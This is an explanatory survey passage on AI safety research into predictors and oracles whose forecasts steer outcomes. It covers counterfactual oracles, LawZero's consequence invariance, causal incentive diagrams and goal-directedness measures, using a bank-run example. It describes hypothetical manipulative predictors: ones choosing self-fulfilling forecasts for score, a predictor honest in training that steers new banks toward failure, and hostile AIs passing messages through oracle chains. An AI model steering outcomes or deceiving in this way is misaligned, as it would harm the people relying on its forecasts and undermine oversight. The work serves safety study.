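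An oracle could also respond to a non-causal connection between its answer and the world. Suppose the same program forecast the bank's chances for yesterday's newspaper, depositors remember the number, and today's answer is hidden. Today's answer cannot change yesterday's forecast, but the program may reason that it probably gave the same answer then as it gives now. If it treats this as a reason to choose one answer over another, its best choice changes from 0.30 to 0.032, the same distorted forecast that a predictor exploiting its readers would choose.

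Hudson and Treutlein call such an oracle acausal. They propose instead an oracle that considers only what its answer causes, and so treats yesterday's forecast as fixed, but they admit that they don't know how to train one. The newspaper could also use differently trained oracles on successive days to make the answers less similar, but these oracles would then have to predict one another.

### Questions about a world without the answer

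Hiding an oracle's answer can prevent the event needed to score it. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment will work, it can score a hidden answer only if it tries the treatment anyway. Similarly, an oracle cannot learn which research project deserves funding if the funders fund no projects when its answer is hidden.

In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. In his own example, a funder is choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits in advance to pick two teams at random if the answer is hidden, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. This comparison makes the question answerable, but the list of teams must be short. If one answer in a hundred is hidden and the oracle can be scored only when its chosen team is one of the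 two, it is scored once in 50 million questions with a million teams, and once in a thousand with twenty.

Several entrants suggested having the oracle predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. One proposal was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum if nobody saw the oracle's answer. In another, the user would promise that, if the oracle gave no answer, she would spend a week observing the world and then write the most useful message she could to her past self. The oracle would predict that message, which could contain scientific results or the locations of disasters.

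These uses could be dangerous because they depend on what happens in the unread world. A commenter worried that another AI might have written some of the forum posts there to manipulate their readers. The oracle would faithfully reproduce those posts, and the manipulation would reach people in the world where the answer is read. The entrant who proposed the weekly message warned that users could increase the danger by passing messages back through a chain of oracles, because a hostile AI that emerged years later could send its own message back the same way.

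In the world where no one reads the oracle's answer, people may also look for a substitute. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist. People there still want an answer, so they build a second oracle, which predicts a world without the second oracle, and so on. The answers passed back up this chain can settle at a fixed point. Having the oracle assume that oracles are impossible prevents the chain from starting, but makes the predicted world less like ours. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that such a world might still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

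Random erasure has an advantage here because a world in which one answer has just been erased is almost the same as the real one, provided that people don't rush to replace the answer. A rule from the contest discussion would prevent this by barring everyone from consulting an oracle after an erasure until the period covered by the hidden forecast has ended. "Erasure insurance" would compensate clients who go without a forecast. At one erasure in a hundred, the premium would be roughly 1% of the payout. The rule breaks long chains of messages, but a hostile AI that emerged within a single forecast period could still send its message back one step.

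### Tests with invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the erasure design on 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict each company's profit. If an erasure occurred, a company made between 0 and 25. If people saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 after an erasure therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5.

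The network learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published predictions. Even a network that has perfectly learned what each company earns when nobody reads the prediction will predict too low when people do read it, by 30% of that unread profit. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions if the questions cover all the companies equally. The plot of the results counts only training episodes with an erasure, so it does not show how many unscored answers the network gave during training.

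The experiment confirms that a predictor trained only on cases where its answer is hidden learns to give the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. It gives little evidence about manipulation, because the network's only input was the company's name, so it had no information about its readers or the random draw that decides whether an answer is erased. The experiment also included no repeated questions or competing oracles.

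Heitzig's 2026 paper works through a calculation for an invented startup whose prospects depend on the oracle's answer. The calculation starts with a formula for how the founder would react to every possible answer. A real oracle would have to learn those reactions, and Heitzig leaves open how it could do so when outcomes are observed only for the answer it gives.

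## Consequence invariance

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, so it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. LawZero wants a predictor that can also describe what would happen if people did read it. It proposes training the predictor on existing records and never rewarding it for what its answers would cause. Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence invariance*. They give an informal training rule and a mathematical definition for it, but have not worked out exactly how the two are related.

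### The Scientist AI Predictor

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's design centres on the Scientist AI Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05. The system is still in development.

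LawZero wants these probabilities to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*. The calculation starts from a *prior*, which gives every possible explanation of the world a probability before anyone looks at the data. Explanations with shorter descriptions get higher probabilities. The calculation then raises the probability of explanations that fit the data well and lowers the rest.

Suppose the newspaper asks how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints 0.8. One explanation of past bank runs is that depositors are nervous, which would make the chance of failure 0.90. Another is that they are fairly calm, which would make it 0.40. The prior treats the two as equally likely, but the records are 5.25 times as probable if depositors are nervous. The posterior probability that depositors are nervous is therefore 0.84, and the answer is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.82.

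The prior and the records completely determine this answer, so it does not depend on whether anyone would welcome a bank failure. It may still be wrong if the records are poor. A real predictor could only approximate it, because the exact calculation would take too much computation.

The training data also separate what people say from what is true. If the bank's president tells a reporter that deposits are safe, the data record only that he said so, and the predictor has to infer whether he was right. LawZero hopes this will stop the predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from, including their attempts to persuade.

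### No reward for effects

The informal rule is that no part of training may reward or rank predictors by the effects of deploying their answers, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired.

The rule covers predicted effects, so it is stricter than a ban on live feedback. Suppose the newspaper builds a simulation of the town and trains its predictor to give answers that keep the simulated depositors calm. The rule forbids this training because it selects answers for their predicted effects, even though no real depositor reads them. The rule also forbids rewarding good effects, because a predictor trained to save banks would have a goal and could pursue it by giving false reassurance.

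The predictor can still learn *about* effects. If an alarming headline caused a bank run in 1932, the records can include both. Lu and Bengio (2026) add in *AI Safety* that causing such a change would not improve the predictor's training objective.

Bengio and colleagues suggest building such an objective in two parts. The first part trains the predictor's beliefs about the records and their causes, such as how readily depositors panic. The second part trains its predictions about the future to follow from those beliefs. A stop-gradient between the two makes the second part treat the beliefs as fixed. The predictor then can't lower its loss on questions about the future by changing its beliefs about depositors, which only evidence in the records can change.

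Once the newspaper has printed a forecast and the bank has failed or survived, the outcome can become an ordinary record for a *later* training run, so influencing it brings no advantage in the current run. But the rule applies only within a run. If LawZero trained several designs and continued with the one whose published forecasts did best, each run could follow the rule while selection across runs favored designs whose forecasts steer outcomes.

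### "What if you were to output q?"

In a summary of an interview with Bengio, Wiblin compares the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. But depositors, unlike the weather, react to forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating each published answer as an intervention. The newspaper supplies a number q, and the predictor estimates the chance of failure under do(published forecast = q). Supposing that q is published can change the predictor's probabilities for later events, but it must not change its probabilities for past events.

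Without that restriction, a forecast could count as evidence for itself. A predictor that usually gives 0.8 to banks with bad loans could infer from a forecast of 0.8 that the bank has bad loans. The restriction gives the question one correct answer for each q, and the predictor doesn't have to find a fixed point.

The predictor still has to learn how people react to numbers that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on do(...) questions generated from small causal models and on records from toy situations set up so that a forecast affects its own outcome. They also require every kind of future event to work by the same mechanism as some past event, so that the records can teach the predictor about it. They defend this by noting that causal laws do not change over time. That is reasonable for physics, but if the town's depositors have never seen a forecast from a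 machine they trust, old records may contain nothing very similar to how they would react. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these counterfactual questions accurately is still an open problem.

### Choosing what to print

Once the newspaper knows what each number would do, it still has to print one of them. Bengio and colleagues call a forecast consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

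Here Q is the predictor, y is the statement that the bank will fail, and x is any background information. This is the condition for a self-consistent prediction, f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response function. If the predictor is accurate, the solutions for the bank are again 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854.

The posterior does not rank these forecasts. If the predictor chose among them, any criteria it had learned during training would be hard to inspect. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the scaffold and require its criteria to be explicit and audited.

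They accept several kinds of criteria, including calibration on the fixed records and the predictor's own estimates of harm. Another is the *residual*, the difference between q and the probability the predictor gives when told to suppose q. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can print one with a small residual.

In the bank example, a rule that prints the number with the smallest residual seems purely technical but affects whether the bank fails. The outer solutions have endless decimals, so the predictor, whose answers have a limited number of digits, can't give them exactly. If the newspaper prints 0.15, the bank fails with probability 0.1486, so the residual is 0.0014. If it prints 0.5, the residual is exactly zero. More digits would shrink the first residual but never eliminate it, so the rule would always choose 0.5 over the safer 0.146. An auditor who checked only that the rule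 was explicit and concerned with accuracy would approve it.

The scaffold's harm check might catch this. It measures how much printing a number, rather than nothing, changes the log-odds of a harm, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). People have to choose the harm and the threshold for blocking a number. If they choose the bank's failure as the harm, printing 0.5 raises the log-odds by about 0.85 and printing 0.854 raises them by 2.6, while printing 0.146 lowers them by 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first two and allow the third.

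Audited code also depends on accurate answers from the predictor. Suppose the predictor adds three percentage points to the chance of failure whatever number the newspaper asks about. The two lower solutions then disappear, leaving about 0.91 as the only consistent forecast. If the scaffold printed 0.91, the bank would fail with probability 0.88. The same error would make the harm check overstate the danger, so the scaffold might well withhold the forecast. But small errors in the predictor could still determine which forecasts are available, so it matters whether training favours some errors over others.

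### Relabelling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry, because it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. The formal definition of consequence invariance is meant to capture the absence of any such preference. For example, someone who wants a fair coin to land heads treats the two sides differently, while someone who only wants to predict the coin has no reason to.

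Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to complete possible worlds. In their model, a world specifies which statements are true, which causal laws hold, which answers the system publishes and how every chance event turns out. The *past* consists of the causal laws, the training records and anything that could have caused those records. The *future* includes the published answers and their effects.

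A relabelling, written σ, pairs each world with a world, so that no two worlds go to the same place and none is left out. It has to meet two conditions:

- The past must be the same in each world and in the world it becomes.
- Any set of worlds must have the same prior probability before and after the relabelling.

Swapping heads and tails meets both conditions for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the swap fails the second condition. But symmetries can still exist when the outcomes are not equally likely. Suppose a bank that nobody has read about will fail if a draw from ten numbered tickets gives 1, 2 or 3, and survive otherwise. A relabelling cannot swap failure with survival, because their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, but it can swap tickets 1, 2 and 3 with tickets 4, 5 and 6. "The bank fails" then becomes "the draw gives 4, 5 or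 6", which is just as likely.

Relabelling a question means replacing each event in it with the event it becomes. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if it gives the same answer to every question and its relabelled version:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In the ticket example, it would have to give the same probability to "1, 2 or 3" as to "4, 5 or 6".

The definition extends to training objectives. Relabelling a predictor Q gives another predictor, σQ, with the same answers attached to different questions. An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). A predictor that gives a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and another that gives it a 0.6 chance of tails are equally wrong, so an invariant objective must give them the same loss. An objective that gave one of them a lower loss because someone hoped for heads would not be invariant.

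A training process is invariant if the probability of moving from one predictor to another stays the same when both are relabelled. Training may still correct the two predictors of the coin, but it must correct both at the same rate.

The bank's response function has a symmetry of its own, f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p), so the bank fails with probability 0.18 after a forecast of 0.2 and survives with probability 0.18 after a forecast of 0.8. If we leave aside the option of printing nothing, and the prior treats every published forecast as equally likely, a relabelling can swap failure with survival and each forecast p with 1 − p. If an invariant predictor's probabilities of failure and survival add up to 1, the probabilities of failure it gives for printing p and for printing 1 − p must also add up to 1. The predictor that always added three points to the chance of failure would break this rule, because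 its two probabilities would add up to 1.06.

An invariant predictor can still be wrong. For example, it could add three percentage points when the forecast is below 0.5 and subtract three when it is above. Both outer solutions would then disappear, leaving only 0.5. These errors determine which forecast the newspaper can print, even though they do not favour failure over survival.

### Why the posterior is invariant

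Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant, which matters because it is what training aims at. Write P₀ for the prior, D for the training records and P for the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on D. The probability of a relabelled question is

P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The records belong to the past, so relabelling leaves them alone and D can be replaced by σD. The fraction then contains only relabelled events. Since relabelling does not change the prior probability of any event, removing σ everywhere leaves the value the same:

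P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x).

If the prior gives two futures the same probability and the records do not distinguish between them, conditioning on the records leaves their probabilities equal. The proof does not cover the imperfect predictors that arise during training. For these, Bengio and colleagues require the objective and training process to be invariant, and they use this requirement as one part of their argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

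### A number that obeys its forecasts

One of their examples shows what the definition can rule out. A whole number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, a predictor publishes the probability that the number will go up. If this probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, the number goes up with exactly that probability.

Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could move the number to any value and still be accurate. To bring the number to 10, it could forecast 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. The number would then reach 10 after 20 steps on average. Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

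Reflecting everything about zero turns each upward step into a downward one, each position z into −z, and each published chance q of going up into 1 − q. This relabelling is legitimate if the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely. The predictor's chance of going up from 5 must then equal its chance of going down from −5. In general, the forecasts at z and −z must add up to 1, so the forecast at zero must be 0.5.

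The table gives the forecast of an upward step for three predictors that steer.

| Current number | Steers toward 10 | Steers toward 0 | Steers toward 10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predictor that steers toward 10 fails. Its forecasts at −5 and 5 add up to 1.5, and its forecast at zero is 0.75. A predictor that steers toward any other nonzero target would also fail, because it could pass only by steering just as strongly toward the target's mirror image.

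The predictor that steers toward zero passes, because reflection leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is awkward because a predictor that chose its outputs to make the world more predictable might steer this way. A number held near zero is easier to predict than one that wanders freely, and each forecast of 0.25 or 0.75 has a better expected Brier score (0.19) than a forecast of 0.5 (0.25).

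The predictor in the last column also passes, because it is equally likely to reach 10 or −10 first. But it reaches one of them after about 18 steps on average, while a number moving up or down with equal probability would take 100. If both ends were harmful, the symmetry would not prevent the harm.

Another relabelling might rule out these predictors. In a second example, the numbers are arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and chance decides the starting position after training has ended. A relabelling can then rotate the circle, moving every position. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an invariant predictor cannot drive the number toward any particular position. The protection the definition gives therefore depends on how many symmetries a situation has, which they do not analyse for realistic cases.

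### Where the protection runs out

In this definition, the prior is the standard of neutrality. In the example of the number that starts at zero, the reflection was legitimate only because the prior assigned equal probability to all published forecasts. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the system publishing the forecasts that steer toward 10, those forecasts would have been the posterior, which is always invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies will depend on the prior in this way.

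The choice of records matters for the same reason. Someone who wanted the bank to fail could train the predictor only on records of banks that collapsed after alarming headlines. The posterior would still be invariant, because the records count as part of the past. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce a particular effect, and they do not analyze deliberate attacks.

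Invariance places no constraint on the predictor's answer where the past already determines an outcome, because no relabelling can move that outcome. Near-symmetries add no constraint either. Suppose the bank's chance of failing after a total panic is 0.91 instead of 0.90. Swapping failure with survival now changes some probabilities, so the swap is no longer allowed, and the rule that followed from it no longer excludes the predictor that adds three points everywhere. Few real banks would have an exact symmetry of this kind.

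The model always contains some finer symmetries, because it represents chance as many equally likely random bits, like the numbered tickets. But the definition compares only questions that the predictor can accept, which have a limited length. A newspaper in a real town can ask whether the bank will fail, but it may have no way to ask about the event that corresponds to "the draw gives 4, 5 or 6".

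Invariance cannot replace accuracy, since a predictor that always returns 0.5 is also invariant, but the two requirements complement each other. If the ten tickets must all get the same answer and the answers must add up to 1, each ticket gets 0.1 and the bank's failure gets 0.30, which is correct. The constant predictor's answers for the ten tickets add up to 5 instead of 1.

The treatment of published answers also leaves a gap in the mathematics. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal language in which they define invariance does not include questions containing do(...). The proof therefore does not strictly cover the questions that the scaffold relies on. They expect that the language could be extended to include these questions but leave this for later work.

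### From the informal rule to the formal one

Bengio and colleagues argue that one important way of breaking the informal rule also breaks the formal one. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and an objective scores one higher because deploying it makes the coin more likely to land heads. After the labels "heads" and "tails" are swapped, the same preference for heads would make the objective score the other predictor higher. An invariant objective must give the same scores after the swap, so it cannot contain this preference.

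The argument applies only when a relabelling can swap one outcome for another. An objective that rewards keeping the wandering number near zero breaks the informal rule because it rewards an effect, but reflection about zero does not reveal the violation.

Training can also break the formal rule while following the informal one. When a neural network learns about one sentence, its answers to similar sentences change too. Relabelling may turn a short sentence about a bank failure into a long, clumsy one, and the network will probably learn about the two at different rates. Its updates would then break the formal rule even though no training step rewarded an effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that training would satisfy the rule if every question and its relabelled version appeared equally often. That would help to make the objective invariant, but it is harder to see how it would do the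 same for the network's updates. They have also not established that their two-part objective with a stop-gradient satisfies the formal rule. They call the rule strong and say they may eventually want to relax it.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post that predates the formal paper, makes two broader objections. The first is that the project has not thought through what would follow from success and will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues can reply that their guarantee covers only goals arising within the predictor, and that people can inspect the goals in the scaffold. This reply narrows the claim but does not show that the whole system would be safe. The second objection is that the method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The formal paper answers some of the theoretical doubts. On the practical side, it sets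 requirements for preparing the training data but does not give a complete procedure for meeting them.

Someone who could only ask a trained predictor questions would find it difficult to certify that its training was invariant. Even showing that the predictor itself is not invariant would require finding a symmetry that moves the events of interest, then comparing the predictor's answers before and after relabelling. An experimenter can build such a symmetry into a test, but a newspaper asking about a real bank can only use symmetries that already exist.

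## Causal definitions of an output chosen for its effects

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance by relabelling equally likely futures. The property is hard to check for a real bank because few real banks have an exact symmetry. Causal definitions don't need a symmetry, since they start from a model of what affects what. Some depend on whether a forecast could improve its own score by influencing its readers, and others on whether the predictor would answer differently if the readers reacted differently.

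### A diagram of the bank

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes are decisions, some are quantities the decision-maker wants to improve, and the rest are other relevant facts. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out what a system would have reason to influence if it were optimal for its objective.

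For the newspaper, the decision is the forecast and the goal is a good Brier score. One arrow runs straight from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with what happened. A longer path also leads there:

forecast → depositors → failure → score.

The direct arrow rewards the predictor for matching the outcome. The longer path lets it gain by changing the outcome.

Everitt and colleagues call this second kind of opportunity an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one on the depositors, we suppose that they react as if they had read a different number, while the score still uses the number the newspaper printed. The incentive exists if this changes the expected score under every optimal way of choosing forecasts. The bank has two best forecasts, 0.032 and 0.968, each with an expected Brier score of 0.097. If the depositors reacted to either forecast as if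 they had read 0.5, the expected score would be 0.469, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the goal. This is easy to check because it requires no numbers. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if an event has probability 1 − p after a forecast of p, the best forecast is 0.5. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the predictor has nothing to gain from its readers' reaction.

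The decision must also be able to affect the variable. A predictor that could choose the bank's loans would get a better score, but its forecast can't change loans that the bank has already made. The definition also leaves out side effects. If every optimal forecast happened to frighten the depositors of a second bank that had no effect on the score, the predictor would still have no incentive to frighten them.

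### Four ways to train the predictor

The newspaper could train its predictor in several ways, but only some of them let a prediction's effect on depositors influence the training.

| Training design | Do depositors read the forecast? | Does the fate of their bank affect the score? | Path through depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score published forecasts | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Score only hidden forecasts | No | Yes | Closed |
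| Train only on old records | Yes, after training | No | Closed |
| Score published forecasts with a stop-gradient | Yes | Yes | Open in the town, but ignored in training |

When some forecasts are hidden, the diagram needs separate copies of the bank for published and hidden forecasts. A single copy would contain every arrow in the path, so the diagram would wrongly show an incentive.

With old records, every bank in the training data has already failed or survived, so a forecast made in training can't affect the outcome it is scored against. The forecasts the newspaper later prints about other banks do affect depositors, but they aren't scored. If the newspaper chooses among trained predictors by how well their published forecasts do, a forecast can again affect its own score by influencing depositors.

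The stop-gradient is harder to draw in a causal diagram. Depositors read the forecast and their reaction affects the score, so a diagram of the town has an open path from the forecast to the score. But the training procedure treats the outcome as a constant, as if the arrow from the forecast to the depositors were missing. The path criterion describes predictors that are optimal for the score, and a stop-gradient doesn't train the predictor to be optimal in that sense. The useful diagram is therefore the one that matches what the training procedure computes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that different algorithms can lead to different diagrams, and so to different incentives.

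A closed path can also be misleading, because the system may still choose the same output. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and could earn more clicks by making its users' opinions more extreme. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, which removes the path through the user's real opinions. The newspaper could similarly score forecasts on a simulated bank. But if it built the simulation from past editions and what happened after them, the simulated depositors would react as the real ones do, and the best forecast would again be 0.032.

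Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to the recommender design in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules governing the other variables, including the score, don't depend on one another. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the *original* user would click. In the bank example, the simulation would have to give the chance of failure when nobody has read a forecast.

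*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a training method that does not reward a system for the later results of its actions. At each step, the system has a control incentive over the current state and reward but not over later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a control incentive over both current and later ones. Like other kinds of myopia, this method would not remove the path through this month's depositors.

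### Would the answer change if readers reacted differently?

Applying the path criterion requires first identifying the decisions and goals correctly. Kenton and colleagues propose finding them by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that goes right to reach cheese is an agent if it would learn to go left when the experimenters started putting the cheese on the left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

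In the bank example, the experimenter changes the response function and gives the predictor time to learn the new one. If half the depositors stop reading the newspaper, a predictor that chooses the best-scoring forecast raises its forecast from 0.032 to 0.12. A predictor that only corrects its forecast until it is self-consistent also raises its forecast, from 0.146 to 0.273. Both are agents by the rough definition. LawZero's predictor is also an agent by this definition, because its answer about do(published forecast = 0.2) changes whenever f(0.2) does.

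That would be a flaw if the definition were meant to identify outputs chosen for their effects. The self-consistent predictor changes its answer because a different answer has become correct, just as it would if the bank's loans got worse. But Kenton and colleagues claim only that a system must adapt in this way to be trying to influence something, which allows for systems that adapt without trying to influence anything.

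In the full procedure, the experimenter also removes every effect of the system's output and checks whether the system still adapts. A mouse whose movements no longer changed anything would have no reason to respond to the cheese. A program that just calculates a self-consistent forecast would still raise its answer when the loans got worse, even if nobody read or scored the forecast, so it would not count as an agent.

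By contrast, a predictor that learns from its score would stop adapting if its answers stopped affecting the score, because it would have nothing to learn from. The predictor and its training together therefore count as an agent whose goal is a good score. The same is true of a predictor of comets, even though its answers can't affect the comets. The check therefore shows that training aims at a good score, but not whether the predictor gets that score by influencing the depositors.

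A better experiment for this purpose replaces the response function f(p) with 2f(p) − p, which has the same fixed points. Wherever f(p) = p, the new function also equals p, so the correct forecasts are still 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Depositors react differently to other forecasts. For example, a forecast of zero now leads to failure with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because nobody believes it.

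| What the predictor reports | Original depositors | Half stop reading | New reactions, same fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread answer | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Self-consistent forecast, starting from 0.30 | 0.146 | 0.273 | 0.146 |
| Best-scoring forecast (the lower one if two tie) | 0.032 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

In the last column, the correct forecasts are unchanged, so a predictor whose only objective is to be correct has no reason to change its forecast. The score-maximising predictor changes its forecast because a different one now gives it the best opportunity to steer the outcome.

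This experiment would miss a predictor that influences the outcome by choosing between correct forecasts. To test whether it chooses the forecast with the most predictable outcome, the experimenter could make a rescue slightly less likely, which moves the upper fixed point to 0.875 and hardly moves the lower one. Such a predictor would choose 0.875, while one that corrects its forecast from 0.30 would settle at 0.148. To test whether the predictor favors the bank's failure for some other reason, the experimenter could change what happens after a failure, such as who buys the branches, without changing the chance of failure. An accurate forecast would stay the same, so a different answer would suggest that the predictor's choice depends on more than accuracy.

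The definition of an agent in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) separates the two main cases more directly. It is relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, such as always choosing the best response. If the utility is a good Brier score, the score-maximising predictor is an agent by that standard, but the self-consistent predictor is not, because it outputs 0.146 when 0.032 would score better. Jørgensen et al. point out that anything is an agent relative to a utility function that values all outcomes equally, but that calling it one doesn't help predict its behaviour.

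### Removing one path from the objective

A designer can leave the readers' influence out of the score instead of hiding forecasts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for parts of the world it calls *delicate*, meaning easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, such as political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates it by assuming that the delicate part behaves as it would after some default action.

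If the depositors are the delicate part and the default is to print nothing, the bank's probability of failure in the calculation is 0.30 for every forecast the predictor considers. A forecast of 0.30 therefore gets the best score. This is the same answer a counterfactual oracle would give, even though the forecast is never withheld from the newspaper's readers.

The best answer depends on the default. If the default is to print 0.8, the best answer is 0.82. If the default is always the previous forecast, starting from 0.30, the answers are 0.273, 0.246 and so on, as when the newspaper keeps correcting itself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy, and say it must not depend on the action the system is choosing. They also suggest two simpler defaults: a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or an assumption that it stays the same.

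The system can still respond to changes it didn't set out to cause. In one of their examples, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river to open a short path worth 10. With a path-specific objective, it takes the long path, but if the person is already in the river, it takes the short one. Similarly, the newspaper's predictor would raise its forecast if a rumour it hadn't caused started a run.

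Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on simulated recommenders, with ten types of article and ten types of user who grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. The objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still changed, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which isn't true of depositors who panic at any forecast above 0.25.

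The calculation can also be difficult. For a single forecast, the newspaper could estimate the unread answer by withholding some forecasts at random. But when effects build up over several steps, the designer generally cannot determine from experiments alone how much of the effect passes through each path, and then needs a simulation or extra assumptions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect pursuit of the goal, they consider the most random way of choosing that achieves each level of success. They then find which of these best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare the log probability it gives those choices with the log probability that random guessing gives them.

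Suppose the newspaper's predictor can print only 0.032, 0.146 or 0.5, and the goal is a good Brier score. A predictor that always prints 0.032 gets 1.10 on the measure, which is the natural logarithm of 3 and the highest possible value with three options. One that always prints 0.146 gets 0.14, because assuming it has this goal raises the predicted probability of that output only from 0.33 to 0.38.

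A predictor that always prints 0.5 also gets 1.10, although its forecast is correct. It reliably chooses the worst-scoring option, and the measure gives this the same value as reliably choosing the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the value negative in such cases.

A high value also doesn't show which goal the system has. Of these three options, 0.032 both scores best and is least likely to cause a failure, so a system would choose it whether its goal was to save the bank or to score well. The bank with a slightly smaller chance of rescue would distinguish the two goals, because its best-scoring forecast is about 0.97.

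If nobody reads the forecast, the predictor's goal-directedness toward the bank's survival is zero, because a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect. But the result depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer chooses the answers themselves, any predictor that always gives the same answer to the same question is maximally goal-directed toward giving those answers. Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence of goal-directedness. In a grid world where an agent had to reach a strip of squares, MacDermott and colleagues found that the goal-directedness of optimal behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when they lengthened the strip from one square to three.

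*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a model's performance on an assigned task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities, where 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. If the task were to get a good Brier score, a predictor that could steer the depositors but honestly printed 0.146 would get less than 1. A low value can therefore be desirable when manipulation would improve the score on the task.

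### Incentives and dispositions

An instrumental control incentive is a property of a training set-up, whereas a *disposition*, meaning how a trained predictor would answer in various circumstances, is a property of the predictor. Kenton and colleagues illustrate a similar distinction with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with its design process. Likewise, they say the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

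Suppose the newspaper trains a predictor on the scores of published forecasts until the predictor outputs 0.032, and then fixes its parameters. If depositors later stop reading the newspaper, the predictor may keep outputting 0.032, although this no longer helps its score. In that case it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but training still selected its answer for the effect on depositors. A language model with fixed parameters, however, can change its answer after reading a description of how depositors react.

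Training may not find a way to exploit an open path, and closing the path doesn't guarantee an honest predictor. Imagine a predictor that gives the best possible forecast for every bank in the old records, but outputs 0.854 for new banks in order to make them fail. No predictor has a better training score, but an honest one would score equally well, so there is no instrumental control incentive. This means that training doesn't reward steering, but a predictor can still steer. Good behaviour may not rule out steering either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with bad goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

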